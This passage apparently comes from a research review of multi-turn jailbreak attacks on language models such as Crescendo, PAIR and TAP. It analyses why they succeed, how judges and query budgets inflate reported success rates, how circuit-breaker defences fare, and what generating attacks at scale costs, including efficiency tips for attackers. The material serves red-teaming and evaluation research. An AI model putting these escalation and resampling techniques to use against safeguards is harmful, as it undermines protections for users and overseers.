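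*M2S* (2025) also found that a multi-turn jailbreak rewritten as a single prompt often worked as well as the original conversation, and sometimes better. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their one-message version of Crescendo is impractical because the attacker would have to write the model's replies. The conversation is useful partly because the target writes those replies itself.

#### How far the probe results go

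Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the probes on single-turn exchanges and acknowledge that the probes may detect some difference other than harmfulness. A reply in a long conversation may have a different representation simply because more text precedes it. The probes' high accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test data was also single-turn. The researchers also seem to have split the data by token, so the training and test sets may contain tokens from the same replies.

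The drop when they added the second-to-last turn could also have occurred because that turn makes the exchange coherent, as well as longer. Without it, a final message such as "how did they make them?" is unclear, and the reply is an odd continuation. More generally, the experiment shows that representations change along with the conversation, but not that this change causes the model to comply. Showing that would require altering the representations directly and observing whether refusals return.

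### The test with circuit breakers

The protected version of Llama-3-8B uses circuit breakers, a defence that acts on representations instead of teaching the model to write refusals. Its designers trained the model on harmful exchanges until its representations of them no longer resembled those of the original model. If $h$ is the original representation and $h'$ the new one, the training minimises

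$$\max(0, \cos(h, h')),$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The loss reaches zero when they are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps representations of harmless exchanges as they were. When a reply becomes harmful, the altered representations should disrupt it, sometimes to the point of gibberish.

In its designers' tests, single-turn jailbreaks that the defence had not encountered in training succeeded in only 3.8% of cases on average. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge scored 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the same protected model as successful. The probe results suggest a reason. Circuit breakers disrupt representations that resemble the harmful training examples, which were single-turn exchanges. If the model represents a Crescendo reply as harmless, the defence will not disrupt it.

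The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% doesn't isolate the difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, because the figures come from separate papers with different goals and judges, and Crescendo could try again after a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also attacked the ordinary model, without circuit breakers, in the same way, which gives a fairer comparison. Crescendo succeeded against that model 64.2% of the time, so circuit breakers lowered its success rate by ten percentage points.

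That small benefit varied between goals. Attack success on one of the ten goals fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, which accounts for about two fifths of the net decline. On another goal it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, though this may be due to chance, since each goal had at most 20 attempts. The result supports the premise that defences learned from single messages transfer poorly to conversations, but it covers only one defence on one small model.

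### How much of the conversation the attack needs

An attacker who writes each message after reading the last reply may send some that turn out to be unnecessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how many. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, deleted messages from the beginning, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. Let $v$ be the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde v_k$ the score when the attacker sends only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ the largest loss the researchers accept. The effective horizon is

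$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \epsilon\}.$$

For attacks of three or more turns, this averaged about 50–60% of the original number of messages. In the largest sample, 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 51.2%, or between two and three messages.

The results for two-turn attacks show how often an opening message was unnecessary. The effective horizon of such an attack is either one message or two, so the ratio is either 0.5 or 1. Wei and colleagues tested two attack methods and found average ratios of 0.73 and 0.68. If a share $s$ of the attacks worked with the second message alone, then

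$$0.5s + (1-s) = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.54,$$

and the other method gives 0.64. In more than half of these attacks, the second message worked without the first.

The attacker may still have needed the opening. Wei and colleagues stress that earlier exchanges may have helped the attacker discover the later messages. Because a lucky replay makes the horizon look shorter and an unlucky one makes it look longer, they suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates.

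Crescendo was not one of the two attacks tested, and its messages may depend more on what came before. In the swear-word experiment, removing only the first of three messages lowered the estimated chance of compliance to 17.3%, so that attack seems to have needed all three.

Earlier messages can even make an attack less effective. Wei and colleagues resumed failed attacks from the point where each had scored highest. For one attack method, keeping the full history raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points across six targets, while keeping only the messages needed to reach the same score raised it by 17.4 points. Finding the shorter history took extra queries, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a conversation gradually weakens safety training. Recent context seems to matter more than the total amount.

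### The foot-in-the-door analogy

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) describes Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 study, in which people who had first displayed a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one. The paper hypothesizes that the effect extends to language models. The similarly titled *Foot In The Door* (2024) goes further and applies self-perception theory, which holds that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as cooperative and then act consistently with that view.

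The comparison accurately describes the order of the requests, and there is some evidence that this order works on models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked three commercial models for restricted information. The average compliance rate was 47% when they asked directly and 83% when the model had first answered an easier request of the same kind.

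That experiment does not show that the models were acting on a commitment, because they could also have used an earlier answer as a template. After the easier request, the conversation contained a full answer to a similar question, whereas the direct request came without one. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They tentatively suggest that people in the training text tend to follow through on commitments, and that models learn this pattern along with the language. This would produce human-like behaviour without requiring a model to have a view of itself.

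The foot-in-the-door effect in people is too weak and too poorly understood to explain Crescendo. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found a small correlation (r = 0.17) even under the best conditions, and only when the request served a socially beneficial purpose. It did not find the relationship between effort and compliance that self-perception theory predicts. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identified six processes that may contribute to the effect, including consistency, conformity and commitment, so calling Crescendo a foot-in-the-door attack does not identify its cause.

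Several findings about models also don't fit a psychological explanation. In the swear-word experiment, C and C′ each followed the same two requests, which the model had agreed to, but the model was likely to comply with only one of those two final requests. A desire to be consistent would not depend so heavily on whether the user wrote "it" or named the word. Removing the markers that identified the model's replies made almost no difference to Crescendo, although self-perception requires knowing which actions were one's own. In people, the effect does not depend on the delay between requests, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of the earlier one unless someone supplies it.

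Jordan's experiments show that prior agreement can even make a model less likely to comply. Jordan asked nine models for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserves a particular criticism. All nine complied less often when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic than when they received the request directly, and the average drop was 17.8 percentage points. This was not a full test of the foot-in-the-door technique, because a factual question is not a smaller version of a request for an opinion. It does show that getting a model to agree once is not enough to make it more compliant.

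An earlier answer had opposite effects on GPT-5 mini in two experiments. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, an earlier answer to a similar request raised the share of replies that were not refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's, an earlier factual answer lowered compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%. One possible reason is that a model tends to continue in the manner of its previous reply, which Jordan suggests to explain how models behave after refusing. If so, a model that has just given detailed instructions would give more of them, while one that has just stated neutral facts would avoid giving an opinion. This tendency would also explain why Crescendo's small steps work, since each message asks for something close to what the model has just written.

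## How judges and search budgets affect reported success rates

Crescendo may work because a gradual conversation changes the target's answers, but it also gets many tries, and a judge decides when it has succeeded. An attack's reported success rate depends on how well the judge recognises a jailbreak and how many tries the attack gets. Changing either can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even if the attack stays the same.

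### One judge, two uses

PAIR, TAP and Crescendo stop when a judge reports success, and researchers often use the same judge to measure the results. If the judge misses a success, the attack continues and the judge may still accept a later reply, so the error mostly adds queries. But if the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the attack stops and the failure counts as a success, which raises the reported rate.

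The choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. In one test of TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 evaluator with a cheaper text search that accepted any reply without a listed refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". Against GPT-4 Turbo, this version averaged 5.6 queries per goal, or about 280 for all 50 goals. It had no topic check, so a single run that never found a success should have sent 340 queries, more than that total. The text search must therefore have declared success on every goal. When GPT-4 judged the same results, it accepted 4%. If the text search had also scored the final results, the reported success rate would have been 100%.

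A judge's scores can also steer an attack in an unhelpful direction. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a multi-turn attack that normally kept a new exchange only if its score, from 0 to 100, beat the best so far. On HarmBench goals, conversations that had left the lowest fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases made little difference. Of the conversations that reached the top fifth without succeeding, 8.7% succeeded later, compared with 18.8% of those that peaked between 40 and 60. Once a score was very high, almost no later reply could beat it, so the attack used its remaining queries on exchanges it then discarded. This fits TAP's result that yes-or-no scores worked as well as a ten-point scale.

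### How often judges are wrong

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges for PAIR against human labels. Three experts labelled 100 prompt-reply pairs, and the majority label served as the correct answer. A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counted as successful.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | False positives | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
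| Llama-13B classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal-phrase check from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false positives the worse error. They state that it had the lowest false positive rate, although BERT's was slightly lower in their own figures. All the percentages fit a sample of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other replies, in which BERT wrongly classed two replies as jailbreaks, Llama Guard four and GPT-4 nine. But BERT missed three quarters of the real jailbreaks, so Llama Guard was still a reasonable choice. It is also open source, which lets other researchers reproduce the results.

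PAIR reached a reported success rate of 88% on Vicuna with Llama Guard as the judge, even though Llama Guard misses 47% of jailbreaks, because PAIR kept trying until Llama Guard labeled a reply a jailbreak. If Llama Guard had judged only one reply per goal, the reported rate could have been at most about 53%, even if every reply were a jailbreak.

Repeated attempts could also produce more false positives. If Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7% of all failed replies, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false success would be 52% after ten replies and over 99% after 90. PAIR's results on Claude-2 rule out such a high error rate. The attack sent about 9,000 prompts without a reported success, so Llama Guard must rarely mistake a plain refusal for a jailbreak. Its errors probably occur mainly on replies that discuss the topic without giving the attacker what they wanted. If so,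 false successes are a bigger problem with targets that often answer partially than with ones that refuse outright. False successes can still be very common. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, a panel of judges rejected most of the successes PAIR reported.

For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, used as a judge, had a false positive rate of 13% and missed no successes. Their own labels suggest that its accuracy varied between targets. On PaLM-2, GPT-4 reported that TAP had succeeded on 98% of goals, while the human labels gave 70%. On GPT-3.5, the human labels gave higher success rates than GPT-4 did, at 80% compared with 76% for TAP and 68% compared with 56% for PAIR. GPT-4 must therefore have missed some successes on that target, despite the overall estimate that it missed none. Crescendo's designers added a second judge to check GPT-4's verdicts because of missed successes.

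Judges may also make more mistakes on short replies. In the PAIR and TAP experiments, targets could write at most 150 tokens, so the judge saw only the start of any longer answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reported success falls as targets write more, possibly because judges' error rates vary with length. Some replies that the PAIR and TAP judges accepted might have looked less useful in full.

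#### The same attack under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and assessed the results in three ways. One judge looked only for refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The last was Qwen3-30B, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and gave refusals zero. Their small version of PAIR, with three streams of three rounds, had these success rates on 50 AdvBench goals:

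| Target | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Vicuna under the classifier but much less vulnerable under Qwen3-30B. Differences between attacks varied just as much with the judge. An attack that translated requests into less common languages ranked first of eight under the phrase check, with a 96% success rate, and last under Qwen3-30B, with 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of its final replies from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal but gave the attacker no new information.

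Qwen3-30B was not always the strictest judge. For an attack that hides requests in nested fiction, it counted 37% of attempts as successes, while the classifier counted none. Without human labels for individual replies, it is impossible to tell which judge was right.

#### Equal accuracy can still mislead

Using one judge throughout a study doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, and it gets one attempt per goal. If the judge recognises a share $TPR$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $FPR$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

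$$TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes on the first system, but the figures are 90% and 30% on the second. In practice, other researchers found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a jailbreak, an error that was rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack.

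### Three ways to count success

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" can refer to several different quantities. Suppose researchers run an attack $m$ times on each of $n$ goals, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if run $j$ succeeds on goal $i$ and 0 if it fails. The average success rate is the share of all runs that succeed:

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{ij}.$$

The at-least-once rate is the share of goals on which any run succeeds:

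$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j x_{ij}.$$

Success within $N$ tries is the share of goals for which at least one of the first $N$ replies is a jailbreak. The tries can all belong to a single run, as in a default run of PAIR, which measures success within 90 tries. The Crescendo paper reports that PAIR succeeded in 40% of runs on average, but each of those runs could include dozens of prompts.

If each try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success within $N$ tries is

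$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With a 20% chance per try, this gives 67% within five tries and

$$1-0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

within ten. An attack can therefore have a success rate of 20% or 89% without any change in how it works.

The formula exaggerates the benefit of extra tries when some goals are harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time on a quarter of the goals and never on the rest. The average is still 20%, but ten tries succeed on only about 25% of goals. PAIR's results on GPT-4 in the Crescendo experiments fall between this case and one where all goals are equally hard. Its average success rate of 40% per run would give over 99% within ten independent runs if all goals were equally hard, but it succeeded at least once on only 76% of them.

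Researchers sometimes compare success rates that are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which changes the settings for sampling replies, and 31% for GCG. The new method had 392 replies per goal, while GCG had one. Even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries, so the reported gap can't show which method was better.

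Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B, sampled 50 replies to each at a very high temperature, and found that 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, according to a slightly different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the requests were barely harmful. They considered only one of ten requests in the political category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. But both figures are based on the same requests, so the comparison still casts doubt on how much the more elaborate methods added.

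Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two simple attacks on Vicuna, one using nested fiction and one repeatedly rephrasing the request. With one reply for the fiction attack and up to 25 for rephrasing, the success rates were 32% for fiction and 64% for rephrasing. With at most five replies each, the rates were 66% for fiction and 16% for rephrasing. The second comparison also cut rephrasing from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

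### Five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues used their benchmark to measure how well five multi-turn attacks work, independent of the conditions of their original tests. The attacks were Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-In-The-Door and X-Teaming, which uses several model agents to plan and revise a conversation. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3. Every test used the same 159 goals from HarmBench.

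Each attack ran under two budgets. The larger one followed the attack's original design, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed every attack ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers also compared the verdict of the judge that each attack used while running with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree. Two of these judges gave yes-or-no answers and came from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door. The other used a five-point scale, and Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming all used it while running. On GPT-4o, the attacks achieved the following shares of goals:

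| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

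Crescendo ranked fourth under the original conditions and first under the controlled ones. On GPT-5, it rose from last place to second, behind X-Teaming, even though its success rate fell from 24.1% to 18.3%. It moved up because the other attacks' success rates fell much more, with Chain of Attack, for example, dropping from 81.1% to 11.3%.

The smaller budget lowered the success rates of the attacks that depended most on retries and restarts. Across the four targets, ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 percentage points, X-Teaming 16 to 31 and Chain of Attack 12 to 35. Crescendo's rate rose or fell by no more than about five points. Requiring three judges to agree had the largest effect on Foot-In-The-Door, which lost 59 to 69 points, and on Chain of Attack, which lost 42 to 60.

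Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently and that some newer attacks have higher success rates because of larger budgets or more lenient judges. The best attack in their tests also depended on the budget. When all three judges had to agree, X-Teaming did best on all four targets with the original budget, while Crescendo did best on three of the four with ten exchanges. An attacker who can use 50 exchanges would have reason to prefer X-Teaming.

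The three-judge rule may also be unfair to Foot-In-The-Door and Chain of Attack. Both stop when their own lenient judge reports a success, though they might have passed the stricter five-point judge if they had continued. The other three attacks used the five-point judge while running, so they continued until it reported a success. Part of the collapse in their success rates therefore comes from early stopping, as in TAP's test with the text search. A fairer test would run every attack with the same judge and score the results with a different one.

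The lenient judges seem to have inflated the original rates. On Foot-In-The-Door's conversations, the success rate was less than half as high under Chain of Attack's judge as under Foot-In-The-Door's own, although the two judges usually gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may be tuned too closely to it.

#### Which parts of an attack matter

When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts of Crescendo for parts of the other attacks, prompt generation mattered more than refinement (rewriting failed prompts) or flow control (deciding whether to continue, retry or restart). But they compared rules for refinement and flow control only after choosing the strongest prompt generator, so better rewriting or restarting might matter more for an attack that starts with weaker prompts. The ranking of components also depends on the budget, since restarts can't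 help if the budget doesn't allow them.

Crescendo's prompt writer also did well when the researchers ran one fixed strategy many times. X-Teaming's prompt writer received a new strategy for each run and succeeded more slowly, but after 15 runs the two had achieved similar numbers of goals. X-Teaming's opening questions varied slightly more, but most of the difference disappeared later in the conversations. Much of the benefit of different strategies may therefore come from having more runs. The researchers combined the strongest components into a new attack, which outperformed the attacks those components came from on most of the models tested.

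### Whether turns add anything beyond extra attempts

A five-turn attack gives the target five chances to comply instead of one. Novikova and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Yang and colleagues that repeated sampling may largely explain the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. If so, sending five separate prompts in new conversations would work about as well as holding a five-turn conversation. The opposing view is that earlier turns make later ones more likely to succeed, either because the attacker learns from the replies or because the conversation changes how the target responds.

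Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) take the opposing view in *AutoAdv*. Their attacker model rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's reply and, if the attempt fails, continues the conversation with a new prompt. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 86% of requests when allowed up to five turns and on 35% when allowed one. They attribute the difference to gradual steering and feedback, and suggest that long conversations weaken the target's defences.

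The attempts were not equal, however. Five turns was a maximum, and the attack stopped at its first success, so the 86% is a success rate within five tries. If the attacker had made five independent attempts, each with the 35% success rate of the single-turn attack, it would have succeeded on

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 \approx 88\%$$

of requests. *AutoAdv*'s result is slightly below that. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the conversation itself helped.

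It doesn't rule out a benefit either, because the 88% assumes that all requests are equally hard, and separate attempts would probably achieve less. If five new single-turn prompts had reached only 65%, for example, a five-turn rate of 86% would show a substantial advantage. Reddy and colleagues did not report a success rate for five separate single-turn prompts. A later version of the paper, *AutoAdv* (2025), draws its requests from two benchmarks instead of one but also stops at the first success.

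The scoring rule in the original version is also unclear, because the paper doesn't give the weights. The rule adds up weighted scores for refusal, convincingness and specificity, and counts a total below a threshold as a jailbreak. If all the weights were positive, a vague, unconvincing answer would be more likely to count as a success than a detailed, convincing one. The program may have used negative weights for convincingness and specificity.

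#### How far repetition alone can go

As a baseline without rewriting or conversation, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times, unchanged, at a common default temperature. Qwen3-30B, acting as the judge, found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand put that figure at about 42%. A check for refusal phrases put it at 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as a success.

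These figures also allow a rough comparison with PAIR. If every try had the same chance of success on every request, a 50% success rate within 100 tries would imply about 0.7% per try. Nine tries would then succeed on about 6% of requests, or more if some requests were easier than others. The small version of PAIR in this test, which could send up to nine prompts, succeeded on four of the 50 requests (8%). PAIR's rewriting may therefore have added almost nothing to repetition here. The result may not apply to a stronger attacker model or to other targets, but it shows why comparing an attack with a single plain request is a poor test of the attack.

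#### Evidence that attempts are not the whole explanation

Novikova and colleagues tried to answer the repeated-sampling argument. They compared their attack with Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods, and limited every run to 20 queries, including any that their attack later deleted from the conversation. They reported how often each method succeeded in a single run and in at least one of five runs. On HarmBench goals with GPT-4o as the target, their attack succeeded on 24.4% of goals in one run, while the best rival reached 15.6% in five. Their attack also achieved more in one run than any rival did in five on GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B. The paper's discussion claims this result for four of the six targets, but its data support only three. Extra attempts cannot explain these leads, because the rivals had up to five times as many queries.

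But those rivals were also multi-turn attacks, so the result shows that some ways of using 20 queries are better than others, not that a conversation is better than 20 separate prompts. The rivals also did surprisingly badly. Crescendo succeeded on GPT-4o in at most 6.7% of single runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 79.3% with only ten exchanges. Both studies used HarmBench goals, but with different attacker models and judges. If the attacker models in the newer study were too weak for Crescendo, beating it was easier than it looks.

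Their ablation provides better evidence because it compares versions of one attack with the same query limit. The full attack deletes unproductive exchanges from the target's history but keeps a record of them for the attacker, and it succeeded within five runs on 51.1% of goals. When the attacker also lost its record, success fell to 36.1%. Giving the attacker the judge's explanation of each failure raised it to 48.3%. Information about earlier failures seems to help the attacker even when the number of attempts stays the same. As with PAIR, some of the benefit may come from not repeating failed prompts.

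That ablation concerns the attacker's memory. The evidence that the target's own context matters comes mainly from experiments such as Li and colleagues' comparison of gradual questions with repeated requests, where conversations of similar length had very different success rates. Together, these results suggest that extra attempts explain much, but not all, of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks. How much they explain probably varies with the target. When a model often complies at the first or second prompt, as Vicuna did with PAIR, the attacker has little need for a conversation.

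The most direct test would compare a multi-turn attack with the best of many single-turn prompts, using the same number of queries. Novikova and colleagues leave this to future work. The test would need at least three conditions: the plain request repeated, new single-turn rewrites in separate conversations, and one continuous conversation. Each would need the same number of replies from the target, the same stopping rule, and scoring by a judge that none of the attacks had used while running.

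## What it costs to generate these attacks at scale

A single response-dependent attack is cheap, so the expense matters mainly to people who need thousands of them. Several things can raise the cost. Each step takes several model calls and has to wait for the one before. In a conversation, the target model also processes all the earlier text again at every turn. Many runs fail, and each new goal or target needs a new search. Each of these applies to at least one of the three methods, though some add little.

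### How many model calls an attack takes

PAIR sends the target up to 90 queries per goal. Each query also requires one call to the attacker model and one to the judge, for a maximum of 270 calls. TAP adds a topic check for every prompt.

Crescendo needs the most calls per step: one each to the attacker, the target, the refusal judge, the main judge and the Secondary Judge. After a refusal, the program skips the last two, so the step takes only three calls.

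| Method | Limit per goal | Calls per query | Maximum calls per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30 streams of 3 rounds | 3 | 270 |
| TAP | 340 queries | 4 | 1,360 |
| Crescendo | 10 runs of 10 rounds | 5 | 500 |

The limit for Crescendo includes ten runs because Russinovich and colleagues ran it ten times on each goal to measure average success. An attacker who wanted only one success could stop much earlier. For 50 goals, ten runs of ten rounds each come to 5,000 rounds, or 25,000 calls per target. Sending 50 fixed prompts once and judging each reply would take 100 calls.

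The actual number was probably lower than 25,000. Russinovich and colleagues describe the program as continuing until it succeeds, although their printed algorithm has no instruction to stop. If it did stop, the 281 successful runs on GPT-4 could have been short, but the 219 failed ones used all ten rounds. Even if every failed round ended in a refusal and every success came in the first round, the total would be

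$$219 \times 10 \times 3 + 281 \times 5 = 7{,}975.$$

The test on GPT-4 therefore took between about 8,000 and 25,000 calls.

Calls also differ in size. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR uses far more tokens per query than several other attacks, so its query count understates its cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate the computation in one PAIR step as

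$$c = 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A,$$

where $N$ is a model's number of parameters, $L$ is the number of tokens it processes, and the subscripts stand for target, judge and attacker. In their experiments, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. If the judge and the target are the same size, the judge does roughly eight times as much computation. A small judge model can therefore save more than a small target.

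### Which steps have to wait

An attacker model has to wait for the target's reply before responding to it, but separate streams and runs can proceed in parallel. PAIR can run all 30 streams at once, and each stream has three rounds of three calls, so at most nine calls have to run in sequence. TAP can process all the prompts in one layer of its tree in parallel, which leaves at most 40 calls in sequence. A ten-round Crescendo run has up to 50 calls in sequence.

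If each call took five seconds, PAIR would need at most 45 seconds per goal and a Crescendo run about four minutes. Crescendo's 500 runs would take about 35 hours one after another, but with enough capacity they could all run at once and finish in about four minutes. Waiting for replies limits how quickly a single attack can finish, but it doesn't increase the number of calls.

Running PAIR's streams in parallel can waste queries. If all the streams start together, PAIR sends 30 opening prompts even when the first would have succeeded. Running them one at a time is slower but can take fewer queries, because PAIR can stop at the first success.

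For an outside attacker, the provider's limits may matter more than the waiting time. Commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits, and they may restrict or suspend an account that keeps sending adversarial prompts. Partly for this reason, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's budget in calls to the target. A company testing its own model can presumably lift the limits.

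Only part of the delay in a multi-turn attack comes from adapting to the target's replies. A static script of five messages must also wait for the target to answer each one, because each answer becomes part of the conversation. The script avoids only the attacker and judge calls between messages.

### What rereading the conversation adds

Let each of the attacker's messages contain $u$ tokens and each reply $v$ tokens. At turn $t$, the target's input contains $t$ messages and $t-1$ replies. Over $R$ turns, the total input is

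$$\sum_{t=1}^{R}\bigl(ut + v(t-1)\bigr) = \frac{uR(R+1)}{2} + \frac{vR(R-1)}{2}.$$

With prompts of $u = 50$ tokens, replies of $v = 500$ tokens and $R = 10$ turns, the target reads $2{,}750 + 22{,}500 = 25{,}250$ tokens over the conversation. It would read only 500 if the ten prompts were sent separately. It writes 5,000 tokens in both cases.

The conversation has about fifty times as much input but does not cost fifty times as much, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the prices its researchers paid for several models. At those prices, the target's part of the example would cost:

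| Target | Price per million tokens, input and output | One ten-turn conversation | Ten separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $5 and $25 | $0.251 | $0.128 |
| Grok 4.20 | $2 and $6 | $0.081 | $0.031 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $0.39 and $2.34 | $0.022 | $0.012 |

Rereading multiplies the cost by about 1.8 to 2.6 here. The factor would be smaller for a model that writes long reasoning before each reply, if the provider charges for the reasoning but leaves it out of later inputs.

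In longer conversations, the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. The larger budget in the tests by Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 exchanges with the target. With the same message lengths, one conversation of 50 turns would send 676,250 input tokens, while five conversations of ten turns would send 126,250. Restarting is therefore much cheaper than continuing, and in those tests it also helped Crescendo more. Long conversations can also exceed the target's token limit. In a test against one defence, Russinovich and colleagues could not extend the attack to 30 rounds because the text no longer fitted into GPT-4's 32,000 tokens.

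Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated processing. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of an input and reuses them when a later input begins with the same text, usually at a lower price. In the ten-turn example, only 5,000 of the 25,250 input tokens are new. If the other 20,250 cost a tenth of the normal price, the input would cost as much as 7,025 ordinary tokens. Backtracking deletes only the end of the conversation, so the cached results for the earlier turns can still be reused. Caching doesn't make the replies cheaper or reduce the number of calls, and the attacker still has to wait for each reply.

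PAIR's attacker model processes the earlier attempts in its stream again each round, while the target receives only the current prompt. With the same message lengths, and leaving out the attacker's instructions, the attacker processes 49,500 tokens of earlier attempts over 30 streams of three rounds. Three streams of 30 rounds send the same 90 queries but raise that total to 717,750 tokens. Short streams therefore cost less, and they also worked better in the original tests.

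*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured token counts for jailbreak conversations that people had carried out by hand. The text up to the final request averaged 2,732 tokens, while the attackers' messages combined into a single prompt averaged 1,096. This comparison understates the difference in total input because each turn resends the earlier conversation to the target, and the first figure counts only the last turn's input. A five-turn conversation of that length would send roughly 7,000 to 8,000 tokens in total. But the single prompts reuse messages that people had already worked out in conversation, so their token count leaves out the work of finding them.

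### What failed runs add

A failed run usually costs more than a successful one because it continues until it reaches the limit. If an attack costs $C$ per goal on average, failures included, and succeeds on a share $p$ of goals, each success costs $C/p$.

He and colleagues measured both quantities for PAIR and TAP on 200 HarmBench goals. They allowed 100 calls to the target per goal and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the attacker. Dividing the average number of calls by the success rate gives the calls per success:

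| Target | PAIR: goals jailbroken | PAIR: calls per goal | PAIR: calls per success | TAP: goals jailbroken | TAP: calls per goal | TAP: calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 28.5 | 36 | 91.5% | 16.2 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.5% | 32.8 | 44 | 94.5% | 10.9 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 29.2 | 37 | 85.0% | 27.5 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.0% | 69.5 | 170 | 58.0% | 61.2 | 106 |
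| gpt-oss-120b | 30.5% | 78.8 | 258 | 22.5% | 85.7 | 381 |

PAIR needed about seven times as many calls per success on gpt-oss-120b as on Llama-3.1-8B, and TAP needed more than twenty times as many. TAP needed fewer calls than PAIR on four of the targets but more on the hardest. These figures count only calls to the target, so PAIR's total number of model calls is about three times as high.

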